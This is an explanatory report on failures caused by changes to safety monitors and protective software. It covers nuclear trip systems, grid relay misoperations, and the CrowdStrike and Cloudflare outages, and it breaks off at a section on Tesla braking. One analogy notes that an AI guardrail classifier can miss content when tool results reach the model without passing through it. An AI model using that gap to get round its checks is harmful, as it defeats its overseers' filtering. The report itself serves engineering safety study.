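A fault at Indian Point 3, a reactor in New York State, did not shut anything down, so it lasted almost six months. NRC's *Improper Integration of Software into Operating Practices* (1993), a notice to plant operators, describes the error. It was in AMSAC, a backup system for the rare case in which something goes wrong and the reactor fails to scram. Among other things, AMSAC starts motor-driven pumps that deliver auxiliary feedwater. The logic required a 40-second delay, but a routine half-yearly test on 31 December 1992 showed that the delay was absent. Under certain conditions, the pumps would not have started automatically.

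The operator traced the error to 8 July, when a field technician from the vendor, Foxboro, reinstalled the system's hard drive. The operator had not kept the approved version of its plant's program or arranged for the vendor to keep it. The technician loaded an uncontrolled copy he had with him and tried to adapt it, but the system rebooted incorrectly and failed its test. He edited the software again to fix the reboot and put the delay in the wrong place in the logic. Nobody documented the edit or adequately retested the system afterwards.

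Losing the delay could disable protection because the technician had moved the timer. This changed which signals the timer applied to, or in what order, and so changed when the pumps would start. Simply shortening the delay would normally have made a pump start sooner. Someone who checked only that the program still contained a 40-second timer might have approved the change.

The isolated test that caught this error in December would also have caught it in July. Engineers could have disconnected the pumps, sent the logic a simulated start signal, and timed its output. The system had failed a test that month, which led to the final edit. In that edit, the technician fixed the bad reboot but introduced an error that only a test of the full logic would reveal. Repeating just the failed step, a natural way to save time after a repair, would have missed the error.

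The uneventful half-year was not reassuring either, because a system that faces one real demand every ten years has only about a 5% chance of facing one in a given 176-day period. Demands on a backup like this one are even rarer, because the main scram has to fail first.

The same NRC notice describes three other plants, where people found the problem much sooner:

| Plant and date | What disabled the monitor | How long it went unnoticed | What revealed it |
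|---|---|---|---|
| Salem 2, December 1992 | A mistyped command left the alarm computer waiting for more input, so the control room's alarm panel stopped updating | 90 minutes | An alarm printer recorded a change that the panel did not show |
| Maine Yankee, March 1993 | A technician rebooted a processor to clear trouble indications and disabled the backup scram system | About a day | A plant engineer checked the system |
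| FitzPatrick, November 1991 | A replacement part in a temperature monitor held the wrong algorithm | About a day | A checkout test |

None of these monitors signaled that it was out of action. At Salem, the operators noticed only because the printer received the alarms separately. At Maine Yankee, the technician's response to a warning removed protection that may have been unrelated to the warning. The plant restored its backup scram system by 16 March, three days after the reboot.

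The FitzPatrick case is the closest to a success in the notice. The plant had replaced three circuit cards with bad solder joints in a monitor that averages the temperature of the torus, a large ring-shaped pool of water that absorbs steam from the reactor. The monitor should assume a sensor is broken and discard its reading if it differs from the average by more than 100%, but one module used a threshold of 10%. With an average of 100 degrees Fahrenheit, it would have discarded a reading of 115 degrees from a hot corner of the pool, making the average too low when local heating made an accurate value important. A test the day after the plant discovered the bad cards exposed the error, and staff loaded the correct software at once, but the plant had already declared the channel operable before the test.

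### Changes made in the rush to start up

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, was collecting cases like these before software controlled most plants. In *Must Plant Modifications Lead to Accidents?*, Kletz (1976) observed that start-ups bring many modifications and intense pressure on staff. In one of his cases, a start-up team put a temporary filter in a compressor's suction line, between the compressor and the trip meant to stop it if the suction pressure fell too low. The filter clogged, and the compressor pulled a vacuum on its side while the trip measured the pressure on the other side. Air leaked in and caused a chemical reaction downstream, two pipe joints opened, and the escaping gas caught fire. The damage exceeded £100,000, and the plant lost many months.

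The relation between the instrument and the compressor had changed, and someone had to look at the pipework to see it. The team had not changed the trip itself, and its limit, wiring and logic could all have passed an isolated test with simulated pressures. Similarly, an AI guardrail can miss content when a developer adds a tool whose results reach the model without passing through the classifier, even though the classifier would still score the same on every test set.

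In a second case, the start-up team had an extra valve fitted in case it helped to prevent backflow. The design contractor told them it was unnecessary but not that it was unsafe. Closing the valve cut off the last heat exchanger in a series from its relief valve. The exchanger, built for 50 pounds per square inch, burst at 400 and started a major fire.

In Kletz's most telling example, which involves no accident, a plant's start-up team knew that modifications could be dangerous and tried to check the consequences of each one as they made it. A year later, the plant repeated its original review of pressure relief and found twelve places where the assumptions no longer held. In one, an added inlet pipe could supply more flow than the relief valve could discharge. In another, someone had fitted an isolation valve between two vessels that shared a single relief valve. Some changes had happened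 without anyone deciding on them, such as the corrosion of two valves that should have prevented backflow. Although this is only one plant, it is strong evidence that checking changes one at a time, even conscientiously, can miss problems.

ICI's division adopted two remedies from these discussions. A "modifications man" outside the start-up team, and so away from the pressure on it, would check every change, with those made at night checked the next morning. The plant would also repeat the full relief review after about a year, in case these checks had missed something. Kletz also wanted temporary changes to meet the same standard as permanent ones and advised against using the word "temporary". Southern Nuclear's *Incorrectly Installed Temporary Modification Results in a Condition Prohibited* (2024) reports a more recent case, in which a temporary change at Hatch Unit 2 breached the plant's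 technical specifications, although this alone is not evidence of a fault in safety logic.

### The stop at Flamanville 3

Flamanville 3, in Normandy, was the first new power reactor to start in France since 1999. Its nuclear reaction began on 3 September 2024, and the reactor stopped automatically the next morning. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an industry magazine, a spokeswoman for the owner, EDF, said early findings suggested a possible link to "an inappropriate configuration of the installation". AFP's *New French nuclear reactor resumes operations* (2024) reported that the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, attributed the stop to "human error". EDF restarted the reactor on 7 September.

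No one has shown that a change to safety logic caused this shutdown. At a French nuclear plant, "configuration" can mean valve positions and the lining up of pipe circuits as well as software settings. ASN used the word for valves and circuits three weeks later, when its inspectors examined how the plant controlled configuration changes. ASN's follow-up letter, *Lettre de suites de l'inspection des 25 et 26 septembre 2024* (2024), deals with circuit line-ups, lock-outs and staff training, and does not mention the shutdown. If an operator had left a valve in the wrong position, the reactor's protection could have been responding to a real problem, as at Hatch. Until EDF or ASN publishes the specific error, nobody can say which test would have revealed it.

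The inspection letter is more useful as evidence of the pressures of commissioning. The inspectors were broadly satisfied with how the plant managed these changes. But they found that the start-up had slowed or suspended the regular meetings meant to improve the process, and staff were doing much of the work in real time, with little chance to reflect on it. The group responsible for line-ups was no longer active. At least one operator had received his authorization without completing a mandatory course. Kletz had described much the same conditions half a century earlier.

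EDF had warned that further automatic shutdowns were likely, and by 17 September it was investigating a second (Kacher and Mallet, 2024, *France's EDF investigates second automatic shutdown at Flamanville 3 reactor*, Reuters). ASN concluded in its annual report that EDF had commissioned the reactor in good safety conditions but needed to strengthen its oversight of operations. EDF's spokeswoman said that the first stop proved the safety system was working well. It does show that the system could stop the reactor, but not whether the stop should have been necessary.

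### Whether more protection can make a plant less safe

*Shutdown Systems and Their Effect on Commissioning* (2011), a paper for a conference of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), argues that making a shutdown system more complex may reduce safety overall. It draws on its author's overseas experience commissioning sulfur recovery units, which remove sulfur compounds from gas at refineries and gas plants. The company that licenses the process often provides the first design of the shutdown system. The owner, the contractor, the programmer and others then add instruments or logic based on their own past projects. Each addition has a sensible motive, but together they can cause many shutdowns and restarts during commissioning. The paper considers this a safety problem because a large share of safety incidents occur while plants are starting up or shutting down.

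The paper is one practitioner's account, and its summary gives no counts or durations for the shutdowns. The mechanism is still credible, because additions from several parties can conflict in ways that none of them would notice in their own part of the design. For example, one party's logic might require a gas flow before it permits ignition, while another's stops the gas if there is no flame. Testing each party's additions separately would miss this conflict, but running the combined program against a simulated start-up would expose it before anyone lit the burner.

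It is harder to show that more restarts make a plant less safe. If many incidents occur during start-up, that period is probably dangerous, but the risk of one additional restart can't be calculated from that share. Any comparison of the restart risk with the added protection also has to cover the plant's whole life, because the extra shutdowns may cluster in the first months while the protection remains for decades.

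Suppose the added logic causes ten extra restarts during commissioning, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident, and the plant then faces the hazard in question twice in twenty years. By the same calculation as for a stricter vote, the added logic must lower the chance of an unanswered demand by 0.005 to break even on accidents alone. If nothing else protects against that hazard, even a mediocre trip that works nine times out of ten lowers the chance by 0.9, which easily justifies the ten restarts. But if an existing trip already fails only four times in 1,000, a second trip can lower the chance by 0.004 at most, and the plant would have been safer without it. These numbers are invented, but they show that the author's argument is much stronger against logic that duplicates good protection than against logic that covers an otherwise unprotected hazard.

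Some evidence from the other cases supports the author. Weiss similarly told Krebs that every automatic shutdown at a nuclear plant tests the safety systems and gives something a chance to go wrong. At Hatch in 2008, the flow from one emergency system oscillated, and operators had to take over manually. Kletz describes an added safety measure that did direct harm. Engineers worried that cold ethylene gas from a tank's vent stack might drift to the ground and ignite, so they arranged to blow steam up the stack to disperse it. The steam condensed, and the water froze when it met the cold gas, completely blocking the stack. With its relief route closed, the tank ruptured, although the leaking gas did not catch fire. The company had agreed to the measure more than a year in advance, so this was not a hasty start-up change either.

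The argument against removing protection is that the plant is then exposed when a real demand occurs. Kletz's compressor burned because its trip could not detect the vacuum, and for 176 days the backup pumps at Indian Point might not have started. Commissioning is a particularly bad time to remove a trip, because untested valves and operators unfamiliar with the plant probably make real demands more frequent. After five stops in a week, a team can also easily blame the trip for what may be a problem with the process.

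A reasonable response is to review new trips during design, when they are easy to remove and nobody is waiting to restart the plant. Reviewers could ask whoever proposes a trip to name the hazard that the existing protection misses. This would screen out many duplicates without disabling a trip merely because it had been inconvenient.

### Changes that never appear in a report

Five of the reports described here concern a single reactor, Hatch Unit 2, but this does not mean that it is especially prone to mistakes. American nuclear operators must report such events to the NRC, which publishes them. Weiss told Krebs that non-nuclear plants do not publicize their unusual events, and he expected that they had experienced similar ones. The published cases therefore cannot show whether chemical plants have more or fewer such failures than reactors.

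Calculating a failure rate requires the number of changes as well as the number of failures. A company that reports three shutdowns after online edits may have made ten edits or ten thousand. Kletz had more trouble finding serious incidents caused by modifications that needed formal funding approval than ones caused by small or hurried modifications. He thought the approval process gave technical staff time to notice problems. This is likely, but plants may also make far more small modifications than large ones, and his cases do not include the number of either.

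People rarely report successful changes. Kletz describes one from 1972, when a plant replaced a vessel damaged by erosion with a temporary pipe 36 inches across. The drawing office designed the pipe and its supports properly, engineers checked the connected equipment for erosion, and the plant was back in full production within nine days of finding the leak. The case is known mainly because two years later a badly designed temporary pipe failed at Flixborough, another British plant, and the explosion killed 28 people. Without more reports of successful changes, it is difficult to tell which precautions distinguish safe changes from dangerous ones, since teams whose changes failed may have taken many of the same ones.

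The reports probably also underrepresent disabled trips, which are recorded only if a test or an accident reveals them. Indian Point's error became public because the plant had a test scheduled for New Year's Eve.

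## Failure records and surveys from grids and control systems

Owners of American transmission lines and power stations must report misoperations of their protection systems every quarter. Their records include many failures too small to prompt a published incident report, and there are enough of them to compare different kinds of mistakes.

The usual safety monitor on a power grid is a protective relay. It measures the current and voltage on a line and signals circuit breakers to disconnect the line when the readings indicate a short circuit, which engineers call a fault. Disconnecting a healthy line is an unintended shutdown, although customers may still receive power by another route.

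### How companies code a misoperation

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability rules for the grid, collects the reports in a database. Each report includes a cause code. Four of the codes cover human performance, according to the *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, NERC's regional body for the Great Lakes and Mid-Atlantic states. The table lists these four codes beside similar mistakes on the reactor trip.

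| Cause code | On a power line | On the reactor trip |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect settings | An engineer issues a wrong setting, perhaps because a model of the grid is inaccurate | An engineer specifies a limit of 2.75 bar instead of 3.75 |
| Logic errors | The relay's program combines its inputs wrongly | The program closes the valve on one high reading, where two should agree |
| Design errors | The drawings omit a connection | The drawings put the shutoff valve on the wrong pipe |
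| As-left personnel errors | A crew leaves a test switch open or puts settings into the wrong relay | A technician leaves an input forced at 3 bar |

ReliabilityFirst attributes 39% of its region's misoperations from 2020 to 2024 to these four codes. Equipment codes account for 44%, and the remaining 17% have an unknown or other cause. Relay failures are the largest single category, followed by incorrect settings.

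The division between human and equipment causes is less clear than these percentages suggest. One equipment code covers the circuits that carry measurements to the relay, and ReliabilityFirst acknowledges that problems there have both human and material causes. These circuits include current transformers, which reduce the thousands of amperes on a line to a few that a relay can measure. NERC's *Protection System Commissioning Program Review Project* (2022), a slide presentation, attributes a significant portion of misoperations to errors involving these transformers, mainly wrong ratios, reversed connections and transformers left short-circuited. These are all human mistakes, but a company could easily record them under equipment.

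Companies choose the codes themselves. A committee of engineers reviews each quarter's entries for ReliabilityFirst and asks for corrections, but companies often decline to make them, or find the root cause later and forget to update the entry.

The totals also mix unintended shutdowns with failures to act. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, a study of NERC's data, reports that unnecessary trips are by far the largest group and lists incorrect settings as their leading cause on power lines. A setting that makes a relay too insensitive stays hidden until the relay's own line has a fault, so this finding does not prove that most wrong settings make relays too sensitive.

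When such an error surfaces, it can be the more serious failure. In 2024, an as-left error in ReliabilityFirst's region kept protection from disconnecting a generator during a fault, which could have damaged the generator. The misoperation scored 0.94 on a risk scale, and ReliabilityFirst wants the average score to stay below 0.6.

### Faults that commissioning should have caught

None of the codes separates mistakes in new or changed protection from mistakes in old protection. In 2019, staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, tried to estimate something close to this. They read a sample of the database's written descriptions and judged whether the commissioning tests in an engineering guide could have detected each root cause. They counted a miswired current transformer, because the error was present from the first day, but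 not a relay that broke later. FERC and NERC's *Joint Review of Protection System Commissioning Programs* (2021) reports that the tests could have detected the causes of between 18% and 36% of misoperations.

The upper figure is twice the lower one, and the staff acknowledged that both depend on how well companies filled in the free-text fields. The estimate was also made in hindsight. A tired crew will not always find a fault that a test could have found, so better commissioning would probably prevent fewer misoperations than the range implies. The estimate covers newly built equipment as well as changes to equipment already in service.

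The estimate led FERC, NERC and the regional bodies to examine the commissioning practices of eight power companies and one contractor. Participation was voluntary, and the evidence came mainly from the companies' own survey answers. Seven of the eight companies had a formal commissioning program, but none of the programs was as comprehensive as the guide recommends. No company set out all the key elements of its program in a single document.

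Most participants' procedures also did not require the group responsible for commissioning to review the drawings and specifications before construction starts. The guide recommends this review because a test based on a wrong drawing will pass if the crew followed the drawing. One company relied on a quality check inside its own design process, and the contractor reviewed designs only when its contract required it. FERC and NERC cite an earlier misoperation at a generating plant where workers followed outdated drawings and connected a new relay to the wrong cable, which caused a false trip.

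Four of the eight companies let the same crew install equipment and commission it. A crew that knows the installation can work faster, but it may assume that its own work is right. A few participants used years on the job, without any objective assessment, to decide whether staff were qualified to test. Some did not log temporary changes fully, so a jumper wire could stay in place after the work ended. One company's written procedure differed from what its crews did and was worse, because it could have let unapproved design changes through.

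One company tested its relays against only two of seven types of fault. A high-voltage line has three conductors, called phases A, B and C, and a fault can connect any one phase to the ground, any two phases to each other, or all three together. The company tested only phase A to ground and all three phases together. Suppose a simple relay trips when the current in any phase exceeds a limit, and its phase B input is dead. It would pass the first test, which doesn't involve phase B, and the second, because the currents in A and C are enough to trip it. But it would not trip during a real fault from phase B to ground.

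Several participants skipped functional tests, which check that all the parts work together, after changes they considered minor. One skipped them when engineers changed only the current at which a relay acts or how far along the line it detects faults. This is partly reasonable, because changing a number doesn't affect the wiring, and a wiring test won't reveal that 2.75 should have been 3.75. But the new setting still needs a separate check against the intended value, especially because incorrect settings are a common cause of misoperations.

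The regional bodies had nominated companies with unusually high or unusually low misoperation rates. Comparing the two groups could have shown whether companies with better practices had fewer misoperations, but FERC and NERC describe the practices without matching them to the rates. The recommendations are therefore based on the judgment of experienced engineers, and the survey does not measure how much any of them would help.

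### Why a falling total is hard to interpret

Misoperations in ReliabilityFirst's region fell 52%, from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. Fewer storms could lower the count even without more careful testing, because there would be fewer faults for relays to respond to incorrectly. NERC therefore also calculates a misoperation rate, which divides misoperations by the total number of times protection operated. ReliabilityFirst reports that its rate has fallen too, so fewer storms are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

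The misoperation rate is higher in the first and last quarters of the year, even if the relays perform no worse, because winter brings less lightning and so fewer correct operations.

ReliabilityFirst believes that its quarterly reviews have helped, and it suggests that companies have reduced human errors by replacing old designs. The human performance codes' share of the total fell only slightly between 2020 and 2024, and incorrect settings and as-left errors remained the most common among them. That share should have fallen much more if better commissioning were the main reason for the decline. Equipment failures must have declined almost as quickly as human errors, and better commissioning explains little of that, since many relays break only after years of service.

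National figures show the same trend, with the same uncertainty. NERC's *2023 State of Reliability* (2023) describes a downward trend in the number, rate and impact of misoperations. According to RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs*, misoperations played a part in 46 of 70 transmission events in 2023 and 34 of 60 in 2024, and NERC thought its task forces and workshops had probably contributed to the drop. With so few events, chance alone could easily produce such a difference.

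WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives 53 misoperations among 1,223 operations in the western region, a rate of 4.3%. In a Midwestern region, the rate was nearly 6% in 2024, the lowest in six years. In *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, Bernhagen expected a similar rate for 2025. The two regions' rates are not directly comparable because one covers a single quarter and the other a year. Bernhagen's team has also worked on data quality, and better reporting can raise or lower a rate even if the relays behave the same.

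The American Public Power Association (2026) reported that NERC's review of 2025, published in June 2026, found measurable improvements in reliability alongside new risks to the grid. NERC (2026) plans to publish its first annual analysis of misoperations by the end of the year. The analysis will examine events in depth for protection engineers instead of adding another metric. It may therefore explain mechanisms that cause codes don't capture.

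### How a test completes a vote

Nuclear records show that checking a safety monitor can shut down a healthy plant. In *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, a study for Idaho National Laboratory, Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012) searched reports of 383 American reactor shutdowns from January 2007 to July 2012 and selected 96 that a better system or process might have prevented. Reactor protection systems were the source of 16 of the 96, and 5 of those 16 arose from a half-trip that nobody had noticed.

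In a half-trip, one of the two votes needed for a shutdown is already present. On the chemical reactor, this happens when a miswired transmitter permanently votes to close the valve. If a technician then tests a second channel and puts it in the tripped state, as the procedure requires, the logic solver has two votes and closes the valve, even though the pressure is 3 bar and the technician has made no mistake. The hidden vote came from a failed circuit card at one reactor and from heat-damaged wiring at another, where a loose screw probably caused the damage.

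Even without a hidden fault, the test makes an unintended shutdown more likely. With one of three channels in the tripped state, a trip on either of the other two is enough to stop the plant. A momentary spike on one channel shut down a reactor this way while staff were testing another channel.

Fifteen of the 16 protection-system trips happened during testing or maintenance, compared with 45 of the 96 shutdowns overall. The study's selection criteria inflate both figures, because ongoing testing or maintenance was one of three conditions that could qualify a shutdown for inclusion. The half-trip count is therefore more useful for understanding how these shutdowns happen than for estimating how often they do.

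Some of the trips also trace back to changes in the test procedures. In one case, a revision added a step that interrupted a control loop. In another, the people who revised the procedure had not fully considered how the test equipment would affect a trip circuit. At the St. Lucie plant in Florida, a 1998 change to the test method left a circuit ready to actuate throughout the test, and a human error triggered the trip in 2011. A plant that reviews changes to its safety logic but not to its test instructions would miss all three of these changes.

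Quinn and colleagues suggest indicating half-trips automatically, so that staff can repair the failed part before they test another channel. Many plants can also bypass the channel under test instead of tripping it. With four channels, this leaves a two-out-of-three vote. With three, it leaves two channels that must both vote for a shutdown, so one dead channel would prevent a shutdown until the test ends.

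Another suggestion is to test less often. For a part whose failure only a test would reveal, Nuclear Engineering International gives the usual approximation for the chance of failure on demand as P ≈ ½λu, where λ is the part's failure rate and u is the time between tests. Doubling the interval therefore halves the number of tests that could stop the plant, but doubles the chance that the part will have failed when it is needed.

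### Wrong numbers in every channel

A half-trip depends on two separate events, but some errors affect all the channels at once. Bickel (2008), in *Risk implications of digital reactor protection system operating experience*, reviewed the first generation of digital protection systems at seven American nuclear plants. The records, which covered 1984 to 2006 and about 145 years of combined operation, contained 141 events. Of these, 26 had a common cause, usually sensors or channels that were out of calibration at the same time.

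Six of the common-cause events were more severe. In these, staff mistakenly entered incorrect sets of constants into all the redundant channels. The constants are numbers used by the program that staff can change without rewriting it, such as the reactor's limit of 3.75 bar. These events are real examples of the weakness that the voting formulas predict, in which every channel uses the same wrong number.

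One of the six also involved an error in a software update, which Bickel explains in the later article in Nuclear Engineering International. In the original design, a failed sensor raised an alarm, and staff put its channel in the tripped state until they had repaired it. The update let the program switch to a backup sensor instead, and if the backup failed too, the program used the last good value. If several sensors failed, it would keep using old values indefinitely and could fail to respond to a real demand.

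A software review found the error after the program had run for more than 2,700 hours, or about 16 weeks. Tests before release had missed it. No event in that time had required the missing protection, but the discovery still seems to have led to a shutdown. The operator's report, which Nuclear Engineering International lists among Bickel's references, describes a shutdown that the plant's technical specifications required because the protection computers were inoperable. The update would have passed tests that failed one sensor at a time, because the fault appears only when several sensors fail together.

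Bickel argues that hidden software errors add little to the total risk. After extending the records to 1979–2008, he counted 40 common-cause events, and errors in calibration, hardware and data handling outnumbered software errors by more than 30 to 1. He notes that older, hardwired systems also contain hidden errors, and describes two at the Millstone 1 reactor that went unnoticed for about ten years.

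The comparison depends on a single software event, so the result could owe much to chance. At the usual 95% confidence, the expected number of such events over the period could have been nearly five, which would bring the ratio closer to 6 to 1. The count also omits undiscovered errors. The Millstone cases are good evidence against the claim that digital systems are uniquely prone to hidden errors, but they also suggest that ten years of records may miss some. Bickel's broader point is better supported. Most of the shared failures came from calibration and data, so a plant that tests its program thoroughly but loads its constants without an independent check is still exposed to the more common problem.

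### Changes as a share of incidents

HSE, the British regulator, tried to measure the role of changes more directly. Its *Out of control* (2003) analyzes incidents involving control systems and assigns each a primary cause. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentages for 34 incidents, and the counts in the table are calculated from them.

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
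|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Engineers can fairly conclude from this that changes to working systems are a recurrent cause of trouble. However, the 20% figure represents only seven of the 34 incidents. Even if the 34 were a random sample of all such incidents, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 37%, and nothing suggests that the sample was random. The incidents are also old, because HSE kept the analysis from the first edition, published in 1995.

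The 6% for installation and commissioning and the American estimate of 18% to 36% measure different things. HSE classified each incident by the stage at which its primary cause arose. FERC's staff asked whether commissioning tests could have found the fault, regardless of who introduced it. A wrong limit in a specification would count as a specification error for HSE and as a missed commissioning fault for FERC.

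These records can't be used to estimate the chance that a particular change will go wrong, because they don't include the number of changes. NERC's rate divides misoperations by the number of times protection operated. Bickel's data give about one severe event with wrong constants per 24 years of operation. That would mean one bad load in 16 if each plant had loaded new constants every 18 months, or one in about 290 if it had loaded them monthly. Reform would be urgent at the first rate, while the second might reflect fairly careful work.

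Regulators are still working on the more basic task of collecting failure data. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026, examines event reports from 2016 to 2023 and industry records going back to 1997. It recommends that the NRC consider whether to add digital failures to the data it routinely collects.

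## Protective software sent to many machines at once

A wrong setting in a power-line relay usually disconnects one line, but a security software company can send the same change to millions of machines within minutes, so one mistake can reach them all before anyone notices. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single fault affects every customer's machine, much as it could affect all the redundant channels of a safety system.

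### A missing twenty-first value

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, software that watches computers for signs of attack. Its sensor, the part that runs on each computer, works partly inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. An ordinary program that reads an invalid memory address normally crashes alone, but the same fault in the kernel stops the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, an update to the sensor's detection rules caused this fault and crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024).

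CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to sensor version 7.11, which the company released in February. This version could look for attacks that abuse named pipes, channels programs use to exchange data. The file defining the type of rule used to find these attacks listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.

The mismatch did no harm while the 21st field held a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, because the sensor then did not need to read a value. All the rules in CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there, and so did the four rules it sent to customers in March and April. One of the two rules it sent on 19 July required specific text in that field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity of this kind, the sensor tried to read a 21st value, used an invalid memory address, and crashed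 the machine.

A program called the Content Validator had checked the new rules against the definition file before release, so the check also depended on the sensor receiving 21 values. The power company that connected a relay to the wrong cable had made a similar mistake by trusting outdated drawings.

Loading the new rules on one Windows machine would have exposed the fault almost at once. CrowdStrike ran such a test with a sample rule for each new type of rule, but relied on the validator for later rules of the same type. It also drew confidence from the four earlier releases, which were weak evidence because none of them used the field with the fault.

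### Why the rules skipped the stages

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two release routes. CrowdStrike tested new sensor code automatically and manually, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone. Customers could also keep chosen machines one or two versions behind. The detection rules, which the company calls Rapid Response Content, did not go through these stages. CrowdStrike designed this second route to keep up with attackers and classed the rules as configuration data because they changed no code.

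Keeping the most important computers on an older version of the sensor would not have protected them if that version was 7.11 or later, because the same rules went to all of those versions. The distinction between code and data also gave little protection, because the data determined which part of memory the code would read. HSE counts parameter settings in industrial plants as software, and a similar policy at CrowdStrike would have closed this gap.

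CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. If the crashes were spread evenly over that time, about 109,000 machines crashed each minute. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet come online, but it could not repair those that had already crashed. The sensor keeps its rules on disk and starts early in the boot process, so a restarted machine could crash again before it downloaded a correction. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online again after almost six days, and about 99% after almost eleven. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

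CrowdStrike then made the sensor check that a value exists before reading it. Its build tools now compare the number of fields with the number of inputs, and its automated tests use a non-wildcard value in every field. Any one of these measures would have prevented the July crash. The company also began testing every new rule and releasing it first to a small "canary" group, then to wider groups, waiting at each stage to collect data. Customers can now choose where and when to accept new rules. Staged release is the more general remedy because it can limit the damage from faults that nobody thought to check for.

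### A firewall rule that blocked nothing

Cloudflare's web application firewall inspects requests to customers' websites and blocks those that look like attacks. The company tests new rules on real traffic in "simulate" mode, a form of shadow mode, to measure false alarms and make sure that the rules would cause no trouble in full production. On 2 July 2019, a rule in this mode brought down most of the network for 27 minutes.

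A regular expression, which is a pattern for finding text, caused the outage. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, reduces the faulty part to `.*.*=.*`, which means "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". The matching software tries different ways to divide the text between the first two "anythings", backing up each time one fails. Matching "x=x" takes 23 steps, "x=xx" takes 33, "x=xxx" takes 45, and a string with 20 x's after the equals sign takes 555. These figures fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of x's after the equals sign. By that formula, 1,000 x's would take about a million steps.

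A safeguard against excessive processor use would have helped, but engineers had removed it by mistake weeks earlier while rewriting the firewall to use less processor time.

The rule had also passed its isolated tests. The test suite sent many requests through the firewall and checked that it blocked the attacks and let the harmless requests through, but did not check processor use. Graham-Cumming found that the suite had taken no longer with the new rule, so timing the tests would not have revealed the fault either. Presumably the test requests lacked the kind of text that set off long searches in real traffic. Cloudflare planned to profile the performance of every rule and to switch to a matching engine with a guaranteed limit on running time. The guarantee is more dependable than profiling because it doesn't require testers to guess which input will cause trouble.

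In simulate mode, the rule ran but its decisions were not enforced. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), an independent analysis, lists running simulated rules on the same machines as enforced ones among the contributors to the outage. Shadow mode therefore isolates a rule's decisions but not its use of resources such as processor time and memory. Engineers could isolate those too by copying the traffic to separate machines, which costs more. They could instead limit the trial rule's processor time and memory and stop it when it exceeds either limit, although this only covers the resources they thought to limit.

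Other monitors under test could also disrupt a live system if they share its hardware. New trip logic running in shadow mode could set off the watchdog on a reactor's live controller, but not if it ran on a spare one. A new AI classifier that scores live conversations could slow the chatbot down if both use the same processors, even if nobody acts on the scores.

The first alert came three minutes after the release, but Cloudflare's engineers needed another 15 to identify the firewall as the cause. They then had trouble reaching their own control panel, because the login system ran on the network that had failed. At 14:07 UTC they switched off the firewall worldwide, in effect making it fail open by hand, and traffic recovered within two minutes. Customers went without the firewall for 45 minutes, until 14:52, though Cloudflare's other protections kept working.

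### Turning off a test tool

In 2019, Cloudflare released software in stages but exempted firewall rules from this process. After an outage that year, it planned to stage the rules too, but still release them globally at once in response to active attacks. Six years later, during an urgent security fix, a change that bypassed staging caused another outage.

In December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Its firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection, and engineers were gradually raising this limit to 1 megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025). They noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Since the tool had no effect on customer traffic, they turned it off through a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds.

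Cloudflare turned off the testing tool with a killswitch, its standard way to disable a misbehaving rule. The tool ran its test rules through a rule whose action was to "execute" another set of rules, and nobody had ever applied the killswitch to that kind of rule. The software correctly skipped the test rules but then tried to read their results, which did not exist. On an older version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software, this caused errors for nearly every request to the affected sites. Those sites, which accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic, were down for about 25 minutes.

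The faulty code had gone unnoticed for many years because, as with CrowdStrike's missing value, nobody had taken the one step that would expose it. The engineers had followed the written procedure, and they were right that the tool did not affect customers while it was running. But turning it off changed how the firewall processed live requests, just as removing a bypass at the Hatch nuclear plant let a pending stop signal through.

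A staged release would probably have exposed this fault on the first few servers, if they handled some of the affected sites. Cloudflare had decided to stage such changes after a longer outage on 18 November, which began with an automatic update to the bot-detection classifier, but it had not finished the work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes the December change as "seemingly innocent". Its harmless appearance may be why nobody thought it needed as much caution as the memory limit.

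Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan covering both outages, concludes that nearly instant deployment is often useful but "rarely necessary". By May 2026, the company had introduced a system that releases configuration gradually, monitors the servers and reverses a bad change automatically. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), servers that cannot read a new configuration now keep using the last good one where possible. If they have none, each product fails open or closed, depending on which does less harm. Keeping the old configuration is usually better than failing open or closed, because the service continues with protection that is only slightly out of date. Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages, which is plausible, but this is the company's own judgment, made within weeks of finishing the work.

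The reforms also carried a risk. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare had an outage that it traced to a change meant to make its network safer. Engineers were automating the removal of customers' internet addresses from a service, a job staff had done by hand (Cloudflare, 2026). The change was part of the same program to replace risky manual work, though it did not involve safety logic.

### False braking in Tesla cars

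In the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages, the protective software failed and took down the service. Tesla's case is more like a spurious reactor trip.

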